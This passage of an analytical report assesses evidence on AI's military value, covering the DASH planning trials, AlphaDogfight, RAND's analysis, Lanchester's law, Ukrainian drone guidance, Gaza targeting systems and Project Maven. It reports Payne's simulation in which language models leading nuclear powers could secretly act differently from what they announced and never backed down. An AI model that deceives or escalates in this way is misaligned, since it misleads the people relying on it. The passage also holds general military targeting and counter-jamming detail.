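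Biddle tested this with a computer simulation of 73 Easting, a battle in the 1991 Gulf War in which American armoured forces destroyed Iraqi ones with very few losses of their own. When he simulated the battle as it happened, the Americans lost two armoured vehicles. When he corrected the Iraqis' tactical mistakes and left American technology unchanged, the Americans lost about 48. Correcting only one of the mistakes did not save the Iraqis, so technology still mattered a great deal. The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show why a victory over a poorly trained army is weak evidence of what the same equipment would do against a good one.

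In *Military Power* he also reports that measures of technological sophistication were only weakly related to the outcomes of past battles, and that population, troop numbers and military spending predicted the winner little better than chance. These results count against the assumption that a technological lead turns directly into victory. Technology can still matter, because an average over many battles can hide how much an army gains from better weapons when its opponent uses its forces badly.

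Force employment is harder to test in the same way because the standard datasets do not record how armies used their forces. Biddle therefore had to rely on indirect indicators. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he acknowledged that earlier forecasts based on force employment also had a poor record.

### Where AI may differ from electricity

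Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that their military theory rests on one main case. Ding's book adds cases about economic growth, but these cannot show that the same mechanism determines the outcome of wars. Electricity also spread among great powers that had no nuclear weapons.

Software can be copied faster than power stations can be built. To match Britain's electrical capacity in 1910, Russia would have had to build generators, lay cables and train thousands of people. Today a rival can download an open-weight model in hours, or imitate a closed one by distillation. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can extract much of what they want from the publicly released models on which Pentagon systems depend, without breaking into the systems themselves. Such copying weakens an advantage that comes from having the best model more than one that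 comes from using models widely, because running a model in every headquarters takes chips, electricity and secure networks, which have to be built much as power stations were.

In the discussion of Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is unusual because it replaces workers and so could speed up its own adoption. A model that writes software can help connect itself to an army's databases, test the result and teach staff to use it, whereas a dynamo could not wire a fort or train an electrician. If AI does this well, a shortage of engineers will hold back a latecomer much less than it held back Russia, and the link to civilian talent that is central to Ding and Dafoe's theory will matter less than access to models and compute.

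Still, a model can do this work only where people permit it. Restrictions on the system prevented the American official from connecting other software to the models on GenAI.mil, and better programming ability alone would not have removed those restrictions.

### The forecast of slow effects

Ding and Dafoe estimate that AI will transform armed forces around the 2050s. They get this date by applying electricity's timetable to AI, starting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They argue that writers who expected the transformation within ten to twenty years confused rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption by armed forces.

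The projected date depends heavily on which invention starts the count. The First World War began about 48 years after the practical dynamo of 1866, but only about 28 years after the transformer of 1886. Adding these intervals to 2012 gives 2060 or 2040. Ding and Dafoe also cite evidence that general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity as time has gone on, which points towards the earlier date.

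Since 2023, access to AI has spread faster than electricity's record would suggest. One sign is the quick uptake of GenAI.mil. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) also reports that NATO announced in August 2026 that its version of the Maven system was fully operational. That was about 14 years into the deep-learning era. In 1880, about 14 years after the dynamo, the electrical transformer had not yet appeared.

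They expected AI to bring its main gains in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, and less from new weapons. This forecast has held up well so far. Much of the documented American use is of this kind, from Maven's intelligence analysis to the paperwork on GenAI.mil.

The evidence on results is more favourable to a slow timetable. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again in the war on Iran, even with help from AI. One war cannot settle the matter, since bombing often fails to achieve political aims even when the attacker chooses targets well. But such a failure is what Ding and Dafoe would expect now, when armed forces have the technology but have not yet reorganised around it. Their forecast would look wrong if, well before 2040, forces with better AI began to regularly beat otherwise similar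 opponents.

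## Trials and simulations: AI on military tasks

The ideal way to measure what AI adds to an armed force would be to give two similar teams the same military task and let only one use AI. States can't run this comparison in a war, but they can in a laboratory, and the US Air Force has come fairly close since 2025. Other researchers have let programs fly fighter aircraft, calculated how cheap drones would fare against better ones, and put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers.

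### The DASH experiments

In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, software developers spend each two-week sprint in Las Vegas building tools for one part of battle management, which means deciding which aircraft and weapons should deal with which problem. The first sprint brought developers together with American and Canadian personnel, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force said afterwards that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

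In DASH-2, in July 2025, six companies and one team of Air Force programmers worked on a single decision: which available weapon system should attack a given target. The developers watched crews work without help and then built their tools. The final runs compared people alone with people using the software. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, told reporters that the staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. From these figures Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster:

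*staff: 960 seconds ÷ 3 plans = 320 seconds a plan*

*software: 8 seconds ÷ 10 plans = 0.8 seconds a plan*

*320 ÷ 0.8 = 400*

This ratio combines the software's 120-fold gain in speed with a 3.3-fold gain in the number of plans. A commander who needs one good plan benefits mainly from the speed. The eight seconds also seem to cover only the software's own work, not the time an officer would need to read the ten plans.

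Reading the plans matters because, the general added, they "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that assigned a heat-seeking weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. The official press release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive and described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

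Both statements can be true, since people also write plans that would not work, but the Air Force gave no scores for the two groups that would confirm this. It did report a projection that one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, which implies that this tool was wrong about three times in ten during the trial. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, 90 of every 300 would be faulty. An officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours to check one problem's solutions. In practice the officer would look only at the few the software ranked highest, so the quality of the ranking would matter far more than the number of plans.

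DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with harder problems. American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan airstrikes, move aircraft from damaged bases, investigate a strange electronic signal and protect a disabled naval vessel. Their plans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% were viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute, and that 97% of the best system's plans met the same standard.

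The comparison is between the best of several systems and the typical performance of the staff, and the Air Force did not release the other systems' scores. The winning company's developers had also prepared the briefing pack by reformatting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages into a form the software could use, as Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

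The 48% probably understates what an experienced staff can do with familiar work. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside normal training, put the participants under time pressure and gave them about 20 pages of new material. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. But the problems were new to the software too, and in war, tired and junior people also face unfamiliar problems. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said, and that may give it a real advantage on tasks done in those conditions.

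DASH-3 did little to test how the software handled weather, a known weakness and the source of the general's example in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced airfield closures and delays manually. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and one participant described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions".

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of these tools in a larger experiment called MASH. One program recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting units. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and now completed five or six. Some of the improvement may have come from the team's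 week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026) that analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled the previous results.

MASH's more lasting achievement may be the software that let competing companies' programs exchange data. If it works outside the laboratory, the Air Force can replace a weak tool without rebuilding the rest. It could not easily do that with the parts of Maven built around Anthropic's model. A later DASH experiment used the same approach, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* gives no figures for its speed or accuracy. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but they will be harder to score.

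### How much faster is the whole strike?

Planning is only one part of an attack. Suppose an air force takes three hours from spotting a target to hitting it, including the time to confirm what it is, get approval, arm the aircraft and fly there. Planning takes 19 of the 180 minutes. If software cuts planning time by 90%, the upper figure that Ohlund gave for DASH-3, planning takes 1.9 minutes and the whole cycle 162.9. In general:

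*share of the cycle saved = planning's share of the cycle × share of planning time saved*

Planning takes 19 of the 180 minutes, so making it ten times faster saves (19 ÷ 180) × 0.9, or about 9.5%, of the total time. Even instant planning would save only 10.6%, so going from ten times faster to 400 times faster saves less than two more minutes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If an officer spends five minutes checking the software's plan, the saving from tenfold faster planning falls to 6.7%.

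The Air Force's own model of battle management supports the same conclusion. It has 13 steps between a problem and an executable plan, and the software in DASH-3 did one of them. If all 13 took equally long, cutting the time for that step by 90% would shorten the whole process by 7%. Doing the same for the three steps that MASH covered would shorten it by 21%.

A small time saving matters much more than it seems to when a target is about to move or when there are many targets at once. If a missile launcher leaves its position after 170 minutes, only the faster force hits it. A team that plans one strike at a time needs almost 13 hours to plan 40 strikes at 19 minutes each, but only 76 minutes at 1.9 minutes each. If enough aircraft and bombs are ready, planning is the bottleneck, and the software removes it. If ammunition is short, as in the earlier example of the brigade with too few shells,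 39 of the 40 plans wait in a queue. Wartime targeting rates give some idea of how often each situation arises.

### From games to fighter aircraft

Flying an aircraft in combat is a different problem from drawing up a list of plans, and the methods for it came largely from games. In reinforcement learning there are no labelled examples. A program tries an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its parameters so as to collect more reward in total:

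*best policy = the policy that maximises the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂ and r₃, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Games suit this method because they have scores and a computer can play millions of them without damaging anything. Google's DeepMind and other laboratories developed the method on Atari games, Go and StarCraft.

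DARPA applied the method to air combat in its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s, armed only with guns, against one another. In August 2020 the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated rounds.

Those rounds showed that a program could learn to manoeuvre and shoot better than a good pilot under the rules of the simulation. But the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no real sensor can do. The program also took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid pilots to practise because the aircraft may collide. Close-range gunfights are also rare in modern air combat, which is usually decided by missiles at much longer range.

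How much risk the program took depended partly on the reward its developers had set. If the reward is +1 for shooting down an enemy and −L for losing one's own aircraft, and every fight ends in one or the other, a program that maximises its average reward will attack whenever its chance of winning is above L ÷ (1 + L). That threshold is 50% if L is 1 and about 91% if L is 10. A force might sensibly choose the first value for a cheap drone and the second for an aircraft with a crew. Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a RAND study of automated mission planning, that reward functions can change a program's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly. They add that faster simulations, which allow more practice, tend to be less realistic.

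Flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, tested whether the skill would carry over to a real aircraft. Learned programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within about 2,000 feet at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. The flights are evidence that such programs can control a fighter safely at close quarters, but DARPA did not publish who won, so they don't show whether the programs can beat human pilots in the air. Getting pilots to trust AI was a separate difficulty. In an earlier DARPA test, according to TWZ, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

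By 2026 the Air Force was buying uncrewed combat aircraft, though dogfighting is only a small part of what it wants them to do. In June it gave Anduril and General Atomics the first production contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to accompany crewed fighters. Six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). In July the first Fury built at Anduril's Ohio factory left the production line, and General Atomics began manufacturing its rival FQ-42A (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*).

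*Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that a Fury had flown with F-35 fighters by September, but that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team. Progress had been quick for a military aircraft but slow for software. Six years after a program won five simulated gunfights, the Air Force had aircraft in production but had not yet shown the teamwork it was buying them for.

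### RAND's four competitions

Trials of existing tools cannot show what happens when both sides have large numbers of better ones. To explore that question, Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, divided war into four contests and considered how AI might shift the advantage in each. Their RAND report offers a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment, so its conclusions rest on argument rather than measurement. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes them in detail.

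Burdette and colleagues expect AI to upset American habits most in the contest between quantity and quality. The United States has long preferred a small number of excellent weapons. Aircraft that fly themselves need no cockpit, ejection seat or years of pilot training, and a force can store them for long periods, as it does missiles. RAND estimates that a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter. Accurate guidance is also becoming cheap, a trend Horowitz has called "precise mass".

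The RAND group thinks AI may help forces hide at least as much as it helps their enemies find them. AI can help the finder by combining satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals faster than any staff. But it could also help the hider by coordinating decoys, generating false radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead. If an enemy cannot tell ten real launchers from 90 decoys, it needs 100 missiles to be sure of attacking all ten.

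RAND also gives a mathematical reason, which is that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But armed forces can live with approximate answers, and the hard cases may be rare. RAND's stronger argument is that no system, however intelligent, can extract information that the sensors did not collect.

The third contest is between centralised and decentralised command. AI could in principle let one headquarters direct everything, or let each unit act alone. Burdette and colleagues think armed forces will instead keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them. Their reason is that headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not, and better processing at both ends does not close that gap.

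The fourth is cyber offence against cyber defence. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a program, while a defender has to worry about all of them. In the long run, AI could help defenders more than attackers if developers use it to write programs with far fewer flaws. But an AI system that guards a network is also a new target, and an enemy who gains control of it may get the whole network. Tests of hacking ability provide more direct evidence of the current balance.

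Burdette and colleagues conclude that the American military should look for ways to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and resistance to cyberattack, none of which comes automatically with a better model. They expect the organisational changes to be at least as hard as the technical ones, which agrees with Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) makes the related argument that drone swarms can restore the power to attack, but only when a force has a clear idea of how to use them.

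### Lanchester's square law

The case for quantity rests largely on a piece of mathematics that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of aircraft on two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which one aircraft of each side destroys enemies. Each side then loses aircraft in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

*rate of change of A = −b × B*

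*rate of change of B = −a × A*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

*a × A² − b × B² = constant*

If the constant is positive, side A wins. If it is zero, the sides are evenly matched and wear each other down together. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, so this is called the square law.

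If A is 300 simple drones and B is 100 better ones, they are evenly matched when a × 90,000 = b × 10,000, so each better drone has to be nine times as effective as each simple one. For example, if a simple drone destroys 0.01 enemies a minute and a better one destroys 0.09, then in the first minute the simple drones destroy 3 of the 100 and the better drones destroy 9 of the 300, so both sides lose 3%. Numbers count twice because the larger side has more shooters and also spreads its losses over more drones.

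RAND's historical example uses the same ratio. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, but by the square law the Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to offset this. RAND suggests that nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage anyone could have over a sophisticated opponent. By the same law, 950 simple drones would beat 300 aircraft that were each nine times as good, and about 300 drones would survive.

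Two forces with equal budgets are evenly matched when the more expensive aircraft's advantage in effectiveness equals the square of the price ratio. At RAND's ratio of 4.7, the more expensive aircraft would have to be about 22 times as effective as the cheaper one to be worth buying for this kind of fight.

All of this depends on assumptions that few battles satisfy:

- Every aircraft can reach and fire at any enemy from the start, and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one.
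- All the aircraft on one side are identical, and their effectiveness stays constant, so nobody runs out of ammunition, learns or panics.
- Nobody hides, uses decoys, withdraws or brings in reinforcements.

If the better side can fight the simple drones a few at a time, for example by attacking from beyond their range or destroying them on the ground, numbers matter much less. Lanchester's linear law covers fighting in which a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. Under that law, the 100 better aircraft would need to be only three times as effective to match the 300. The square law also fits one-way attack drones badly, because a drone that explodes on its target is lost whether or not the enemy fires.

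Biddle found that troop numbers predicted the winner of battles little better than chance, although the square law implies that the larger force should win most of them. The law is more useful as a warning against buying a very few superb aircraft than as a forecast. Large numbers of cheap drones do not necessarily help weak states either, because a country needs a large industry to build 950 combat drones and replace them the next month. The square law therefore supports the levelling position only for opponents who can manufacture on that scale.

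### War games and crisis simulations

War games can capture mistakes of judgement that Lanchester's equations leave out, because people or programs make the decisions. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The players used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then more than a year old.

In a game about the Pacific, one team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost because of the delay. This matters for the DASH results because the Air Force relies on people to catch the software's subtle errors, and here trained officers were slow to abandon a plan even after they had noticed the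 error.

In the other exercise, junior strategists proposed an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the lead instructor thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that generative AI is by design unable to reason its way to a new possibility, but one omission by one older model is far too little evidence for that, particularly as the students missed the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and neither exercise had a comparison group without AI. The exercises do show how a bad AI plan can waste a good team's time.

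In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, with no human players. One country had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without notifying the opponent.

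Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. The ranking depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline:

| Model | Won, all games against other models | Won, no deadline | Won, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | not given separately | not given separately |

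Claude's perfect record comes from only six games, and GPT-5.2's 75% from only eight. Even so, the results reversed completely between the two conditions, which suggests that choosing a military adviser by its average score is risky. A ministry that tested the models only in open-ended crises would have picked Claude, which might have been the wrong choice for a crisis with an ultimatum.

Payne also found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and that no model ever gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the violence. If real governments behaved like this, a state with a large military lead would find it hard to force others to obey. But the players were models, and their refusal to back down may not be good evidence of how states behave. Payne had no human leaders in the same scenarios to compare them with, but he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues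 that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

Every one of Payne's games produced a winner, 86% of them by knockout, whereas a real nuclear exchange could leave both countries in ruins. The result is evidence of which model plays this game better, but it cannot establish that having that model would have made either country stronger.

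Such simulations could give a real advantage to a state that knew which model advised its rival. In earlier work on repeated games of cooperation and betrayal, Payne and a colleague found that each company's models had a recognisable style, and Payne saw similar styles in the nuclear crises. The state could run thousands of practice crises against its rival's model to learn how to provoke or deceive it, which would be easy if the model were commercial and widely available. An army with a weaker model but a good guess about its opponent's might then do better than the models' scores suggest.

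### What changes in a war

The DASH software worked from information that the organisers had collected and checked beforehand. In a war, the enemy tries to stop its opponent from gathering reliable information. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the American military to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. A planning tool in a distant data centre is of little use to a unit that cannot connect to it, and a tool with outdated information about the front may produce a good plan for conditions that have since changed.

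Commanders could also lose part of the gain through how they use it. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for AI because it allows smaller headquarters, which can spread out, move more easily and emit fewer signals for an enemy to find. But extra people also keep a headquarters working when a missile kills a section chief or jamming cuts off the software. In a two-week trial with no casualties, those people will seem unnecessary. The paper proposes that the Pentagon test different staff designs in a real headquarters before it cuts staff.

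In June 2026, without waiting for more trials, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a system that scans intelligence and operational data and gives commanders options within seconds. People still select the targets. Rivals are working on similar tools, including the DeepSeek-based planner from Xi'an. DASH compared American-led crews with and without AI, and no published trial has tested American tools against Chinese ones, so the results cannot show which side is ahead.

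## Evidence from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Unlike the Air Force's experiments, the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran involved enemies trying to jam, deceive or kill the people taking part. Armed forces in all three wars have used learning algorithms to find or hit targets.

### How a drone in Ukraine keeps to its target

Many of the attack drones at the front in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The radio link between pilot and drone tends to fail as the drone nears its target. Russian units place portable jammers beside valuable equipment, and each jammer drowns out the link with strong noise on the same frequencies within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Kateryna Bondar describes these problems in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging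 AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

Machine vision lets a drone finish its attack without a radio link or GPS. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module made up of a camera and a small computer. The pilot flies the drone until the target, such as a moving lorry, appears on the screen, and then flips a switch. A red box appears around the lorry and the computer takes over. One algorithm finds the lorry in each new frame of video, while a neural network adjusts the box to fit its outline. Another algorithm steers the drone towards the box.

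The computer only has to fly the drone without a pilot for a short time. A drone that locks on to its target from a kilometre away and flies at 60 kilometres an hour reaches it in a minute, and spends only the last 18 seconds inside a 300-metre jamming zone.

Some of the benefit comes from simpler technology. VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction, so the drone flies straight through a jammed area and the pilot can take over again on the far side. This needs no learning algorithm, but anyone who compared drones with and without VGI-9 would credit the cruise control's effect to AI.

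Much of the guidance technology is civilian in origin. The maker of the ZIR guidance kit trained its target-recognition model on open-source data and uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. The American firm Skydio first used its tracking software in consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for reconnaissance. Drones on both sides have carried Nvidia's commercial Jetson processors. Bondar put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and Steckler put it at $300 in August 2026, both low prices for a guided weapon.

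Some long-range drones navigate by machine vision. An onboard computer compares the ground below with stored satellite images, which helps the drone cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself. A person still steers most final approaches, and one operator told Bondar that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages before a mission. The refinery attacks may matter more to the war than destroying lorries, but they owe at least as much to analysts and pilots as to the software.

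### What the success rates measure

According to Bondar, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. This is the most quoted number about AI in the war. The number of drones needed follows directly:

*average number of drones per target reached = 1 ÷ share that reach the target*

At a 15% success rate per drone, a unit needs 6.7 drones per target on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3. These averages roughly match Bondar's report that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

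Bondar's estimate rests on interviews, not on a published count of flights. Several interviewees from different units and companies agreed on it, which makes it somewhat more credible, but the companies sell the modules. Bondar also once advised the Ukrainian government (Breaking Defense, 2025).

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the pilot. FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50%. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a $300 module raises the success rate to 75% for either kind of pilot. Without the module, a typical pilot who succeeds 15% of the time spends about $3,300 on drones for every target reached, and a skilled one who succeeds 40% of the time spends $1,250. With it, either would spend about $1,070. The module therefore cuts the cost per target by about two-thirds for the typical pilot but only about 15% for the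 skilled one.

The module largely substitutes for skill. Soldiers can learn to use its autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, which greatly helps an army that is outnumbered and keeps losing trained people.

A drone can also reach its target without destroying it. Ukrainian operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the thin armour that a good pilot would aim for. Units may also have saved their modules for missions that suited the technology, such as attacks on large vehicles in clear weather. They had reason to in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones but began buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced ones.

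A brigade could settle much of this with a small trial, fitting modules to half its drones, chosen at random. With 30 flights in each group, success rates of 15% and 75% would produce about 4 or 5 successes against 22 or 23, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Neither army is known to have published such a trial.

If the estimate is even roughly right, its effect in battle could be larger than the ratio suggests. Lanchester's equations fit one-way attack drones badly, and Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, recommends a different model for them, the salvo equations that US Navy captain Wayne Hughes devised for exchanges of missiles. In simplified form:

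*targets destroyed = (drones launched × share on course − drones intercepted) ÷ hits needed per target*

Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, the defenders can shoot down 10 of those that stay on course, and destroying a target takes two hits. If 15% stay on course, the unit destroys 2.5 targets on average. If better guidance raises that share fivefold, to 75%, the unit destroys 32.5 targets, thirteen times as many. But if the defenders learn to shoot down 70 drones, the unit destroys only 2.5 targets again, even with the better guidance.

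### Countermeasures and copying

The main alternative to AI guidance in Ukraine is fibre-optic control. A growing number of drones are connected to their pilots by a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can watch the target until impact. A fair comparison would therefore measure machine-vision drones against fibre-optic drones as well as radio-controlled drones that have lost their signal. The advantage over fibre-optic drones must be much smaller than four- or fivefold.

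Decoys and camouflage can fool machine vision, although the software sometimes spots decoys that people miss. Engineers have to keep retraining it on new footage. Rain, dust and smoke also hide targets. Steckler adds that drones need to distinguish working vehicles from wrecks and soldiers from civilians, and that the models best suited to this are still mostly in simulations and demonstrations. Every drone system still needs at least one pilot. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes.

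People controlled some of the attacks that look like autonomous warfare. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, which people steered remotely. The head of The Fourth Law described the state of drone swarming in January 2026 as "overstated". This admission is fairly credible because his company would profit from excitement about autonomy.

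Bondar argues that Ukraine leads in drone autonomy and can protect its lead by encrypting the software. An enemy can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks, she writes, but takes much longer to reproduce encrypted code. Encryption does slow copying, but an enemy with its own engineers can use the same open-source tools to train a different model on its own combat video, without decrypting the Ukrainian one.

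Russia seems to have done roughly that. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, found that both countries had been working increasingly on machine-vision drones since at least mid-2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, nobody has fielded a drone that can plan, navigate, and find and strike targets entirely by itself, but Russia has come closest with the V2U. Davis compares the contest to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

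On this evidence, neither side has gained a lasting edge in drone guidance. But the technology has given both armies, one of them from a fairly small economy, cheap versions of abilities that American weapons have had for decades, including automatic target recognition and guidance in the last stretch of flight.

### Israel's target systems in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel has used machine learning mainly to draw up lists of targets. The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza in a year. He said the new system produced 100 in a day during the war of May 2021.

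The number of targets struck each day did not rise at the same rate. Official totals that the Israeli magazine +972 collected in November 2023 work out to about 190 targets a day in the eight-day war of 2012, before Israel had the new system, 140 a day in 2021, when it did, and 430 a day in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. AI probably contributed to the later increase, but Israel also had far wider aims in 2023, and +972's sources described looser rules about what the military could attack.

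In 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 and Local Call that a second system, Lavender, had scored Gaza's residents by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They said a sample check had found that about 10% of those marked were misidentified, which would mean some 3,700 people, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers' account is detailed but anonymous, and the military has not released records that could confirm or refute it.

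American companies supplied more general tools. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the attack of 7 October 2023. Staff used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, and could then check the results against Israel's own target systems. This increase is weak evidence of military value, since use may have started very low and a translated phone call can serve many purposes.

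Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. That September it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli defence ministry unit, after *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing masses of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere within days of the story. A supplier can cut off an army that rents its AI over the internet, but Anthropic could not have done the same to a model already installed on Pentagon networks.

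### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon started Project Maven because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industrial partner. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which Mande and Allen's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (CSIS) describes as combining intelligence and targeting on one screen.

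Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone pictures and mark them with yellow boxes. Analysts check the labels. An officer who selects a target sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer then orders the attack and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this work and moved the information between them by hand.

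Much of the gain that officials credit to AI may come from joining up the data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting information and 3% analysing it. If those figures were exact, software that only put everything in one place could have made them 33 times faster.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best public evidence that Maven saves labour, although targeting is easier in an exercise than in a war.

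Language models came later, with Claude providing Maven's language functions after Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership in November 2024. According to Vision of Humanity, Claude turned intelligence reports into plain language. A former Maven technology chief said such models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

### Targets processed and targets struck

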